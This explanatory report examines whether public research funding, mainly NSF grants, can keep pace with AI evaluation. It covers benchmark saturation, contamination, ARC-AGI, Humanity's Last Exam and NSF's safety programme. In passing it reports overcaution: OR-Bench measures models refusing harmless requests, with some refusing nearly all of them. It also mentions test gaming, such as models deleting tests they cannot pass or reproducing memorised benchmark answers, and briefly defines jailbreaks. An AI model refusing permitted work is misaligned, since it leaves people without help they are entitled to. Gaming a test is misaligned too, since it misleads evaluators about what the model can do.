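# Can Public Research Funding Keep Up with AI Evaluation?

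## How research money reaches an AI evaluation project

AI evaluation uses a defined procedure to measure what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Companies use the results to choose between systems and to advertise their own, and governments use them to write rules and decide what to buy. The most common tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Public research agencies provide part of the money to pay the experts who write the tasks and the engineers who run them. These agencies often take months to choose a project and then fund it for years. AI systems can come close to the maximum score on a new benchmark within a year of its release, so how quickly agencies provide money affects which tests they can usefully fund.

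### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation has four parts: the tasks, the scoring, the set-up in which the system runs, and the interpretation of the result. For example, the tasks in SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of software repair, come from problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. Human programmers had already fixed each problem. The AI system receives a report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a working change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of automatic tests used for scoring. The first set fails on the faulty code and passes if the repair works, and the second checks that the repair has broken nothing else. The system sees neither set and has to pass every test to get credit.

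The set-up covers everything else that shapes the answer: the wording of the prompt, the tools available, the amount of reasoning allowed and the number of attempts. Ten governments and similar bodies have formed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to agree on good practice in evaluation. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to adjust these settings until a model performs at the level they want to measure, a process called capability elicitation. They should do this on different tasks from the ones used for the reported score, since otherwise they fit the settings to the test. The guide also recommends keeping full logs, reporting the margin of error and checking for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online or deleting a test it cannot pass.

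Most of the trouble lies in interpreting scores. Aspen Digital (2025) points out that a calculator beats people at arithmetic without being smarter than they are, and a high score on one narrow test likewise supports only a narrow claim. Low scores can also mislead, because the test itself may be flawed. In 2024 OpenAI paid for a clean-up of SWE-bench in which three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 were kept as SWE-bench Verified. When OpenAI later audited 138 of those 500, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct repairs. It had picked those 138 because one of its models kept failing them, so the share across all 500 is probably lower.

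### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the five best systems each get between 94 and 96 right. On a test that short, luck alone can easily produce a gap of two or three points between equally able systems, so the scores don't show which is best.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an index. It divides the gap between the first and fifth systems by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio *R*, then computes exp(−*R*²). The result approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the index treats a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. On the 100-question test, the standard error is then about 10 points, *R* is about 0.2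 and the index is 0.96. If the fifth system had scored 76, the index would be 0.16.

They applied the index to 60 language benchmarks, and 29 scored 0.7 or more, which they class as high saturation. That count is rough. When they changed how much weight the number of questions carries, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly moved, but fewer than a quarter of them stayed in the same class. The index also flags tests on which all the leading systems do equally badly. The steadier finding is that older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tend to be more saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. Saturation can be good news, because if a test properly measured a well-defined skill, the systems may have acquired it.

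Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data, which inflates its score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Researchers gave it an exercise from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The model solved the exercise, then wrote out the next four in order with their official solutions, including a misspelling ("examble") from the original. Over the whole benchmark, it reproduced 96% of the exercises this way. Its score fell from 100 to 3.66 when the researchers counted every leaked exercise as wrong. Its real ability lies somewhere between the two scores, since it could perhaps have solved many of the exercises without memorising them.

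Benchmark questions can end up in training data without any developer cheating, because benchmarks and their solutions sit on public web pages that developers collect in bulk. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to, treats this contamination as likely even when developers act in good faith, and recommends holding some questions back. SWE-bench Verified held none back. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the official fix or details of the problem statement for at least some tasks, and in February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

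### One project, from call to publication

A university group that wants to build a benchmark of how well AI systems diagnose electricity grid faults might apply to an agency that works like the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of university research outside medicine.

The process starts when agency staff choose a subject and write the call for proposals. UIDP, a membership organization for universities and companies that do research together, says an NSF call can be a letter that draws attention to a research area or a formal solicitation that sets the scope, the funding and who may apply.

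Funding latency is the time from the opening of a funding call to the day a funded team can start work. NSF's timeline chart allows 90 days for writing proposals, then six months for review. NSF's *Merit Review Process* describes three steps in the review: outside experts assess the proposal, a programme officer recommends an award or a refusal, and a division director reviews the recommendation. The wait between submission and answer is the time to decision. NSF aims to keep it within six months for 75% of applicants, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of American biology societies. The newsletter also reports that NSF struggles to recruit reviewers in rapidly developing technologies, a description that fits AI evaluation well.

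After a favourable answer, the chart allows another 30 days for processing. NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions* lists the checks that may take place in that time: whether the budget is reasonable, whether the university is financially sound, and whether its accounts can handle federal funds. The group then has to hire, and three months is a fairly optimistic guess for that.

The next step is to build the evaluation. *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025), by Séb Krier and Zhengdong Wang for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that one benchmark, TheAgentCompany, took 3,000 person-hours. That is about six months for three people working full time. Writing up the results and posting them online might take another month, and publishing in a journal would take longer.

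| Stage | Months in the example | Does a faster review shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the call | not counted | No |
| Call open | 3 | No |
| Review and decision | 6 | Yes |
| Award processing | 1 | No |
| Hiring | 3 | No |
| Building | 6 | No |
| Publication | 1 | No |

The group starts work 13 months after the call opens and publishes 20 months after it opens. If the agency could review proposals in ten days, the group would publish after a little more than 14 months. That would save almost six months, but most of the wait would remain.

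Another reform is to leave a call open all year, which in principle removes the wait for the next deadline but in practice may remove only part of it. NSF's August 2026 call for mathematics, *MPS Mathematical Sciences Research Programs (MPS MathSci)* (2026), accepts proposals at any time, but NSF urges applicants to meet target dates so that their proposals reach the corresponding review panel. Rejection adds far more time than deadlines do. According to NSF, researchers submit an average of 2.3 proposals for each award they win, so a typical group should expect to apply more than once.

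Medical researchers have argued about the same process for longer. In *Rapid, responsive, relevant (R3) research* (2013), Riley, Glasgow and colleagues wrote that US National Institutes of Health funding takes 9 to 11 months from submission, or about two years if the first attempt fails. They also gave an example of much faster review from the 2003 SARS outbreak, when the Canadian Institutes of Health Research reviewed 18 applications and approved four within ten days of submission. But a conventional clinical trial takes seven years or more from application to publication, so saving six months in review shortens the total by only about 7%. The same six months would be 30% of the grid benchmark's 20 months. If the comparison holds, slow review adds proportionately more time to AI evaluation than to medicine, because the work is much shorter.

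The last stage has its own delay, which funders' review procedures don't affect. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* cites an Oxford study that found AI systems often gave wrong health advice. Its participants had used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, but by the time people were discussing the findings in February 2026, OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2.

### Three ways to award the money

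Public funders choose and supervise projects in three main ways. A standard grant is a multi-year award made through a competition judged by outside experts (peer review). A rapid grant is a small or short award decided in days or weeks through a shortened review. In the third model, a programme manager can choose, redirect and stop projects within a programme.

| | Standard grant | Rapid grant | Programme manager |
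|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Agency staff, on the advice of outside experts | Agency staff or a small panel | One official, usually with a superior's approval |
| On what evidence | A full proposal and the applicants' record | A short proposal | Proposals that answer the manager's own plan, then results as they arrive |
| For how long | Several years | Months, up to about two years | A few years, in stages |
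| Who can change course | The team, within the approved scope | The team, though little time remains to do so | The manager |

NSF's programme officers recommend which proposals to fund but, despite their title, do not run the research afterwards under a standard grant. NSF also funds urgent work through a scheme called RAPID and untested ideas through one called EAGER. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) raised the most a team can request from $200,000 to $300,000 under RAPID and from $300,000 to $400,000 under EAGER. The time limits stayed at one year for RAPID and two for EAGER.

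The differences matter most when something changes midway. Suppose that in month ten, with the award signed but nobody yet hired, a new AI system appears that can diagnose most of the grid faults the group had planned to include. Under a standard grant, the researchers can write harder tasks but need the agency's consent to change the project's aims. With a rapid grant, they would have started sooner, perhaps early enough to publish before the new system came out, but the money would have run out just as the benchmark needed replacing. A programme manager could tell the group to start again with harder tasks, or end the project and spend the money elsewhere. How well this works depends on the manager's judgement, and there is no expert panel to correct it.

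Governments can also offer prizes, which pay for a result after someone has achieved it, or award contracts, which buy a specified piece of work from a chosen supplier. Some agencies do the research themselves. For example, the US standards agency, NIST (2026), has begun testing models volunteered by developers, using data it keeps hidden from the developers.

### Why ask for public money at all

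Companies and charities already pay for many of the best-known benchmarks, so public funding needs a justification. Economics provides one, because anyone can use a good benchmark once it exists, and one group's use takes nothing from another's. Esposito and Zhang (2026) build a small model of this in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. Let *V* be the value to everybody of a valid benchmark and α the fraction of *V* that its producer can capture. Society does best if spending continues until the last dollar adds one dollar to *V*. A producer who wants a return stops earlier, when the last dollar adds 1/α dollars. A company that captures a tenth of the value would therefore turn down an improvement worth nine dollars to the public for each dollar it cost.

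In the model, costs also rise over time, because only questions near the limit of the best systems still distinguish between them, and few people can write such questions. Esposito and Zhang support this with pay records from micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI work, where the pay premium for the hardest quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest. That fits their account, although micro1 profits from the scarcity of experts and its tasks include much besides writing benchmarks. The shortfall in private spending is a weaker result than it looks, because it follows directly from the assumption that α is below 1, and they do not estimate α. The result also describes producers who want a return, and a charity that cares about the public benefit for its own sake may behave differently.

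Krier and Wang argue that industry favours benchmarks that improve products it can soon sell, while academia rewards specialised tasks that lead to publications. Questions that neither group has much reason to ask go untested, such as the resilience of energy supply and the risk that an AI system escalates an international crisis. Government has expertise on such problems, and its endorsement could make a benchmark prominent. Krier and Wang propose an office of about ten programme managers who would commission five evaluations in a 12-month pilot, at $5 million each. The pilot would cost $50 million, with half going to the evaluations and half to staff, workshops and outside experts. That is little compared with the billions that companies spend on training models.

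An obvious objection to public funding is that private funders already pay for AI evaluation, and do it faster. Much of the evidence comes from Krier and Wang's own examples. To show that small teams can build influential benchmarks cheaply, they cite FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems; Humanity's Last Exam, which drew a thousand contributors with a $500,000 prize pool; and the ARC Prize Foundation's million-dollar prize. None of these depended on a government office. Krier and Wang also cite Fast Grants as proof that government can move quickly, but private donors paid for it. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, has run its own call for better tests of AI capabilities. Private money also reaches neglected topics. ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained* announced a $25,000 contest for tests of how AI models handle foreign-policy decisions, including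 nuclear ones.

Private money is presumably faster, because a charity or company can skip several of the stages in the table above, but it is hard to say by how much, since none of these examples has a measured funding latency. A benchmark also needs someone to keep replacing its questions after launch, and a one-off prize does not pay for that. Krier and Wang want their proposed office to support existing benchmarks as well as new ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Benchmarks Matter* likewise recommends that the US government fund existing organisations instead of starting from scratch, though the foundation is a private benchmark builder with an obvious stake in that advice.

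The other consideration is independence, because a company that pays for a test can influence what goes into it. Esposito and Zhang expect companies to be more tempted to do this as the score becomes more important. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, suggests that federally funded research centres assess advanced models, reasoning that these centres do not depend on developers' money because their agreements with government restrict outside work. It accepts that adding such an assessor would take more time.

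## How long a benchmark stays useful: ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam

A benchmark's useful life is the time from its release to its saturation. An agency that takes a year to award money loses little if a benchmark lasts five years, but if it lasts five months, the agency may fund a test that can no longer tell the leading systems apart by the time it is released. The ARC-AGI series and Humanity's Last Exam, both built by private organisations, are among the few benchmarks with dates for both the start of the work and the scores that followed.

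### From puzzles to games: the ARC-AGI series

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 to measure how well a system handles a kind of problem it has never seen. Each task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule, such as "all objects fall to the bottom", turns the first grid into the second. The system has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, which ordinary people can do without training.

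Scores on ARC-AGI rose slowly for five years. The best score was 20% in 2020 and about 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in between (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). The benchmark was still unbeaten on 5 December 2024, according to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues' (2024) report on that year's contest. Within weeks, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 76% at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at $20,000 per task.

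Chollet and colleagues started work on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to ARC-AGI, in late 2021. In the 2020 contest, the teams together solved 49% of the hidden tasks, mostly with programs that tried huge numbers of candidate rules, so a good score did not necessarily mean good reasoning. Many tasks in ARC-AGI-2 combine several rules or steps, which makes that kind of search less practical. Chollet's team paid 407 members of the public to try candidate tasks. It released the benchmark on 24 March 2025, according to ARC Prize's list of announcements, a little over three years after starting work.

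In May 2025 the best models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. By December Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, the highest score ARC Prize (2025) had verified for a commercial model. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC-AGI-2 was therefore useful for at most 20 months.

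Some of that rise may come from training on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think assigned the right ARC colour to each number while reasoning about grids of numbers, though the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colours. The foundation suspects that developers, on purpose or not, trained models on enormous numbers of similar puzzles. Developers can have a model write new puzzles and solve them, check the answers with a program, and then train the model on its own reasoning. Keeping the test questions secret gives little protection against this if they closely resemble the public ones.

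For ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, the foundation replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the aim, so the player has to experiment. Let *h* be the median number of actions people needed to finish a level, and *a* the number the AI system used. The system's score for the level is min(1.15, *h*/*a*)². Later levels count for more, with weights from 1/15 to 5/15 in a five-level game. A system that finishes only the first three levels, using twice as many actions as people, gets 0.25 × 6/15, or 10%, for that game.

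At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Squaring lowers scores, but it can't alone explain a result that low. The foundation ends a run once the system has used five times the human number of actions, so any completed level earns at least 1/25, or 4%. To average 0.5%, the model must have failed levels worth at least seven-eighths of the marks.

The foundation built this version much faster than ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) dates the concentrated work to about the middle of 2025, so the build took roughly nine months, or somewhat longer counting the design of the games previewed that July. The foundation set up a small game studio, where each developer kept three or four games in progress, and invited members of the public to test them three times a week. Testing sessions for the previous version had been months apart. The studio tested 414 candidate games and kept 135.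 At $115 to $140 a session, 486 testers would have cost between $56,000 and $68,000 before bonuses if each came once. The foundation found that thinking up new games was often harder than programming them, so money for testing was probably not the main constraint.

### Two scores for one model

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose slowly at first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8% on the official set-up. Then, on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's newest model.

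The two runs used different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness is the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers between steps. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Neither feature is specific to these games.

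ARC Prize had reason to be wary of harnesses. Before the launch, it had paid researchers to write some with three of the public games in mind. A Duke University harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The gain came from a strategy that suited only particular games. OpenAI's features are more general, and the company argued that a benchmark always measures the set-up along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up keeps comparisons fair, and since September it has published both kinds of score.

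Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated depends on the harness. With OpenAI's features, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six reasoning-effort settings, including none, so the score barely reflected how much the model reasoned. On the standard harness, its scores at the same settings ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. In November, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted harness and 70.3% on the standard one. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% on the standard harness for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the benchmark saturated, which would mean it was useful for a little over five months. On the standard harness, it can still rank models from different companies, though the scores then partly reflect how well the models take notes.

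### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam tests academic knowledge and reasoning with 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, built it to be harder than the exams leading models had already mastered. A question qualified only if leading models got it wrong. The experts who wrote the questions and competed for the exam's prizes came from 50 countries, according to the research group Epoch AI.

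Humanity's Last Exam came out on 23 January 2025, about four months after its public call for questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results* places the collection of questions in autumn 2024, and systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, an online reference page, dates the call to 16 September. The work went quickly partly because each question can stand alone, so a thousand people could work at the same time without coordinating. The ARC-AGI-3 games, by contrast, needed a team with a shared engine and many rounds of testing.

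In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues reported a best score of 8% on the full set, by OpenAI's o1, and thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. That forecast was a little early, at least in tests by the company Artificial Analysis (2026), where Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in June 2026 and the next best model scored more than seven points lower. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November, it reported a score of 74.2% with tools. The exam was not clearly saturated 22 months after its release. The peer-reviewed version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), appeared in *Nature* a year after the release, so anyone who waited for it missed more than half of that period.

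The rise from 8% to 74.2% is too large to be explained by differences in testing alone, but the scores in between are hard to compare. Artificial Analysis uses only the 2,158 questions without images, and Claude Fable 5 passed 9% of the questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so its score of 53% partly reflects the older model's answers. Tools such as web search also make scores harder to compare, because a model may be able to look up a fact that it would otherwise have to know. To reduce this problem, the benchmark's makers ran search-enabled models on the questions after release, removed those that were easy to look up and replaced some of them from a reserve, according to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm.

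Mistakes in the answer key are harder to deal with, because the exam was made difficult by removing questions that models answered correctly, and this filter favoured faulty questions. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong official answer, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all the faulty ones, since a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. About one in five of the remaining questions is then faulty. Phan and colleagues had experts review the questions that passed the filter, which should reduce that share, but outside researchers have still found ambiguous questions and wrong answers.

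Faulty questions also lower the highest score a system can get by answering correctly. If a fraction *e* of the official answers are wrong, a perfect system scores only about 1 − *e*. If *e* is 10%, a system that scores 74.2% is about 16 points below the maximum, not 26, so the exam is closer to saturation than it looks.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since issued HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions that they cleaned with help from research communities. Half test reasoning and half test knowledge. Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark without tools and grades every model on all 1,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so a model that cannot read images sees only the text of the 272 questions that include one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, according to the company's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026). The cleaning should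 make the highest achievable score clearer, but scores on the new set are not directly comparable with the old ones.

### When a benchmark is obsolete on delivery

In a simple model, a benchmark's useful life is *T* − *D*, where *T* is the time from proposal until leading systems can do tasks as hard as the ones proposed, and *D* is the time from proposal to release. If *D* exceeds *T*, the benchmark is already obsolete when it is released.

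ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's Last Exam give rough values for *T*. ARC-AGI-3 took about nine months to build and lasted five months on the adapted set-up, so *T* was about 14 months. Humanity's Last Exam took four months to build and has lasted at least 22, so *T* is at least 26 months. Neither team had to wait for a grant, but a university group with a standard grant would. In the earlier electricity grid example, ten months passed between submitting the proposal and starting work. The table shows the remaining useful life in months.

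| Build time | *T* = 14, no wait | *T* = 14, ten-month wait | *T* = 26, no wait | *T* = 26, ten-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11 | 1 | 23 | 13 |
| 1 year | 2 | obsolete | 14 | 4 |
| 3 years | obsolete | obsolete | obsolete | obsolete |

Funding delays do the most harm to quick projects. With *T* at 14 months, a three-month build would have eleven useful months if it started immediately, but waiting for funding uses up ten of them. A ten-day review would restore almost six. The three-year build fails in every column, so a faster decision would not help it.

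But ARC-AGI-2 took more than three years to build, and at its release the best AI systems scored 3%. The model goes wrong here for two reasons. It assumes that recent cases predict *T*, but systems had made little progress on this type of puzzle until late 2024. It also assumes that the team fixes the difficulty at the start, but Chollet and colleagues held their first human testing session in November 2024 and chose the final tasks after that. Humanity's Last Exam went further and checked each question against current AI systems as it was submitted. For such projects, *D* should run from the last time the team adjusted the difficulty, which may be only weeks before release. A grant that lets the team change the tasks late can therefore support a longer build than one that holds it to the tasks in its proposal.

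A team could also try to lengthen *T* by making the tasks much harder, but a test can be too hard to be informative. Chollet and colleagues treat ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5% as noise. In May 2025, a search program from the 2020 contest scored 1.6% and o3 scored 3%, so the test could not tell them apart. On ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark that ARC-AGI-2 was replacing, they scored 17% and 53%.

A team also cannot know *T* in advance. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that AI systems would still need more actions than people even after learning to finish the games. Within six months Astra, on the adapted set-up, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Phan and colleagues, by contrast, overestimated progress with their 50% forecast. An agency that commits three years of funding based on such a guess takes a large risk, unless the project can renew its questions along the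 way.

### What a score near the ceiling is worth

A saturated benchmark still shows that the leading systems have passed a threshold. The ARC Prize Foundation credits ARC-AGI-1 with pinpointing when reasoning models arrived. A government that wants to know whether any AI system can perform a particular dangerous task may need only one clear positive result, and a test that saturates quickly can still provide it.

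Cost can also distinguish systems after their scores no longer do. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. A later model that got the same score for a tenth of the price would be a real advance, but the score alone would not show it.

Inferring real-world ability from a high score is much less safe. ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most things people do. Phan and colleagues likewise cautioned that a high score on their exam would show expert-level performance on questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself show that a system could do independent research.

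A model can score near the ceiling on easy questions and still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, written in groups of four related ones. The top five models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across a whole group. Much of that drop may come from small error rates compounding, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. At the same accuracy per step, it would finish a 20-step job without a mistake 54% of the time.

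## Standard grants: the US National Science Foundation

The public start dates of several awards from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, an NSF programme on AI safety, show how long a standard grant takes in practice. Two private funders, Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, contributed money to the programme and could observe the review, but NSF managed it and made the decisions. "Learning-enabled" covers any system with a machine-learning component, such as a self-driving car or a program that recommends medical treatment.

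### From the call to the first day of work

NSF posted the call on 27 February 2023 and set deadlines of 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024, according to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). It planned to spend $10 million on about nine projects in each round. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Applicants had to define what "safe" meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would stay safe, and explain how they would check this.

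In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Work on at least two of them began in October 2023. Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* lists a $750,000 award running from 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2027, and the GRASP Lab's *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* reports that a University of Pennsylvania team started that month. The call had been open for three months, and review and paperwork took a little over four more. In the electricity grid example, the same stages took ten months.

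Second-round applicants waited about twice as long after their deadline. The University of New Hampshire's $1.5 million project, *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*, started on 30 August 2024, seven and a half months after the January deadline. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* started on 1 October, eight and a half months after the deadline.

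The US fiscal year, which ends on 30 September, may explain the difference. NSF had budgeted one round for fiscal 2023 and the other for fiscal 2024, so staff had four months to finish the first and more than eight to finish the second. Each round's projects started around the end of its fiscal year. If these deadlines explain the difference, NSF can run a whole competition in about four months when it has to.

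A team that had its idea in June 2023, just after the first deadline, had to wait much longer. It could not apply until the January 2024 deadline and probably could not start before late August 2024, about 15 months after having the idea. A team that had its idea in February 2024 had no deadline left.

| Date | The programme | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
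| February 2023 | NSF posts the call | |
| March 2023 | | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | First deadline | |
| October 2023 | First projects start | |
| January 2024 | Second deadline | |
| May 2024 | | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| August to October 2024 | Second-round projects start | OpenAI previews o1, its first reasoning model |
| January 2025 | | DeepSeek releases R1, a Chinese reasoning model |
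| February 2025 | Researchers from the programme hold a workshop | |
| September 2026 | Three-year awards from the first round reach their end date | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly completes ARC-AGI-3 |
| September 2027 | Four-year awards from the first round reach their end date | |

NSF posted the call 15 days before GPT-4 came out, so it had settled the scope before anyone outside OpenAI knew much about the model. The scope excluded research on protecting AI systems against adversaries, possibly because NSF wanted to leave that subject to its cybersecurity programmes. The subject soon became central to the safety of language models. When the programme's researchers met at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025, attacks and defences were one of the four discussion themes, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). They discussed jailbreaks, which are prompts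 that get a model past its safeguards, and the new risks of reasoning models like R1.

### What the projects produced

Few of the first 11 projects set out to build a benchmark like those in the previous section. Judging by NSF's summaries, about eight dealt with controlling robots, vehicles, power grids and similar systems. Two projects, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and the University of Illinois, focused on AI that generates text or other sequences.

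That partly reflects what NSF asked for. In the call, NSF criticised the usual practice of testing a system on a fixed set of examples, because a good score gives only limited assurance about conditions that are new to the system. It wanted researchers to generate test data systematically from realistic but pessimistic conditions and use it as evidence. In a University of Virginia project that fits this description well, the team planned software that finds rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails, then uses them to improve that software. Researchers could run such a generator again on each new version, so it should stay useful longer than a list of questions.

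The UCLA project has the clearest link to a widely used test. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) measures over-refusal, a model's tendency to turn down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, a model should answer a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods in order to watch for them. The paper acknowledges four NSF grants and one from the US Navy's research office. One of the NSF grants is probably the UCLA award, since the subject fits and Cho-Jui Hsieh, the UCLA professor on the paper, attended the 2025 workshop.

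Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench almost entirely with language models. They had Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories and then turn each one into five requests meant to look suspicious but be harmless. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten request was harmless, and about 80,000 entered the benchmark. A smaller "hard" set contains requests that at least three leading models refused.

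When Cui and colleagues compared the votes with experts' judgements, the three models had accepted 96% of the harmless requests but also 16% of the harmful ones. If 10% of the rewritten requests are harmful, the share of harmful requests among those accepted is (0.1 × 0.16) / (0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.16), or 1.8%. The share is probably higher in the hard set, which was chosen from requests that models refused, because models refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones. Humanity's Last Exam had a similar problem, because its filter favoured questions with wrong official answers.

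Cui and colleagues tested 32 models. On the hard set, refusal rates ranged from 3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to 99.8% for Anthropic's Claude 2.1. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

OR-Bench came out in May 2024, eight months after the first projects started. That is quick for a standard grant, but it is unclear how much the programme contributed, because the team had other grants and may have begun the work before this one. OR-Bench's automated method probably mattered more. XSTest, an earlier over-refusal test, has only 250 harmless prompts, all hand-written, and Cui and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B could already answer nearly all of them.

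Researchers were still using OR-Bench more than two years later. In August, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reported results on a hand-filtered set of 962 of its prompts. The filtering should have removed many of the harmful ones. In October, *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) used all 1,319 prompts of the hard set on an experimental kind of model that runs the same layers repeatedly. The UK government's catalogue of tests, Inspect Evals, also lists the hard set as *OR-Bench Hard-1K*, although the test's code is kept elsewhere.

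Both 2026 papers used OR-Bench to check whether their own models had become overcautious. A test can still serve that purpose after the best systems have saturated it, because it does not need to distinguish between them. Both papers also used XSTest, which was already too easy for leading models in 2024.

Cui and colleagues designed their method so that they could keep adding prompts as models changed. The persona paper, however, used a fixed revision of the prompts, which makes its results easier to reproduce. A renewable test therefore needs funding for new versions and users who are willing to switch to them.

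The other projects produced, or planned, more methods and theory than tests. The Pennsylvania team, led by the computer scientist Rajeev Alur, is training a robot to do kitchen tasks such as cooking pasta. According to the GRASP Lab, researchers describe each task in formal logic and use visual examples to show the robot what boiling or spilling water looks like. One of the project's five parts is a set of stress tests, in which the researchers create the situations most likely to make the robot fail. These tests would probably saturate less easily than a written exam, so a long award suits them better.

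In *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild*, Li and Zhu (2025) at Wisconsin say they aim to develop new learning algorithms and theory so that AI systems can recognise inputs unlike anything in their training data. One of their slides shows a model trained on driving footage that labels an unfamiliar object as a billboard, with 95% confidence, and judges it safe to drive on. A theorem about this problem still holds when a new model comes out, though it matters less if developers move to a kind of model it does not cover.

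The 2025 workshop report also suggests that standard grants can support some evaluation work for years. It describes ACAS Xu, a set of small neural networks for avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft, as a popular benchmark for tools that prove whether a network will behave as intended. The benchmark tests what these tools can prove about fixed networks, so progress in chatbots does not make it obsolete. The tools do improve, however, and the organisers of an annual competition in this field keep adding new problems. The workshop participants saw a shortage of good benchmarks for language models, AI agents and robots, and asked for new ones that change over time. Most researchers in the programme came from control theory and formal methods, so they were not the obvious people to build these benchmarks.

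### What NSF's six months leave out

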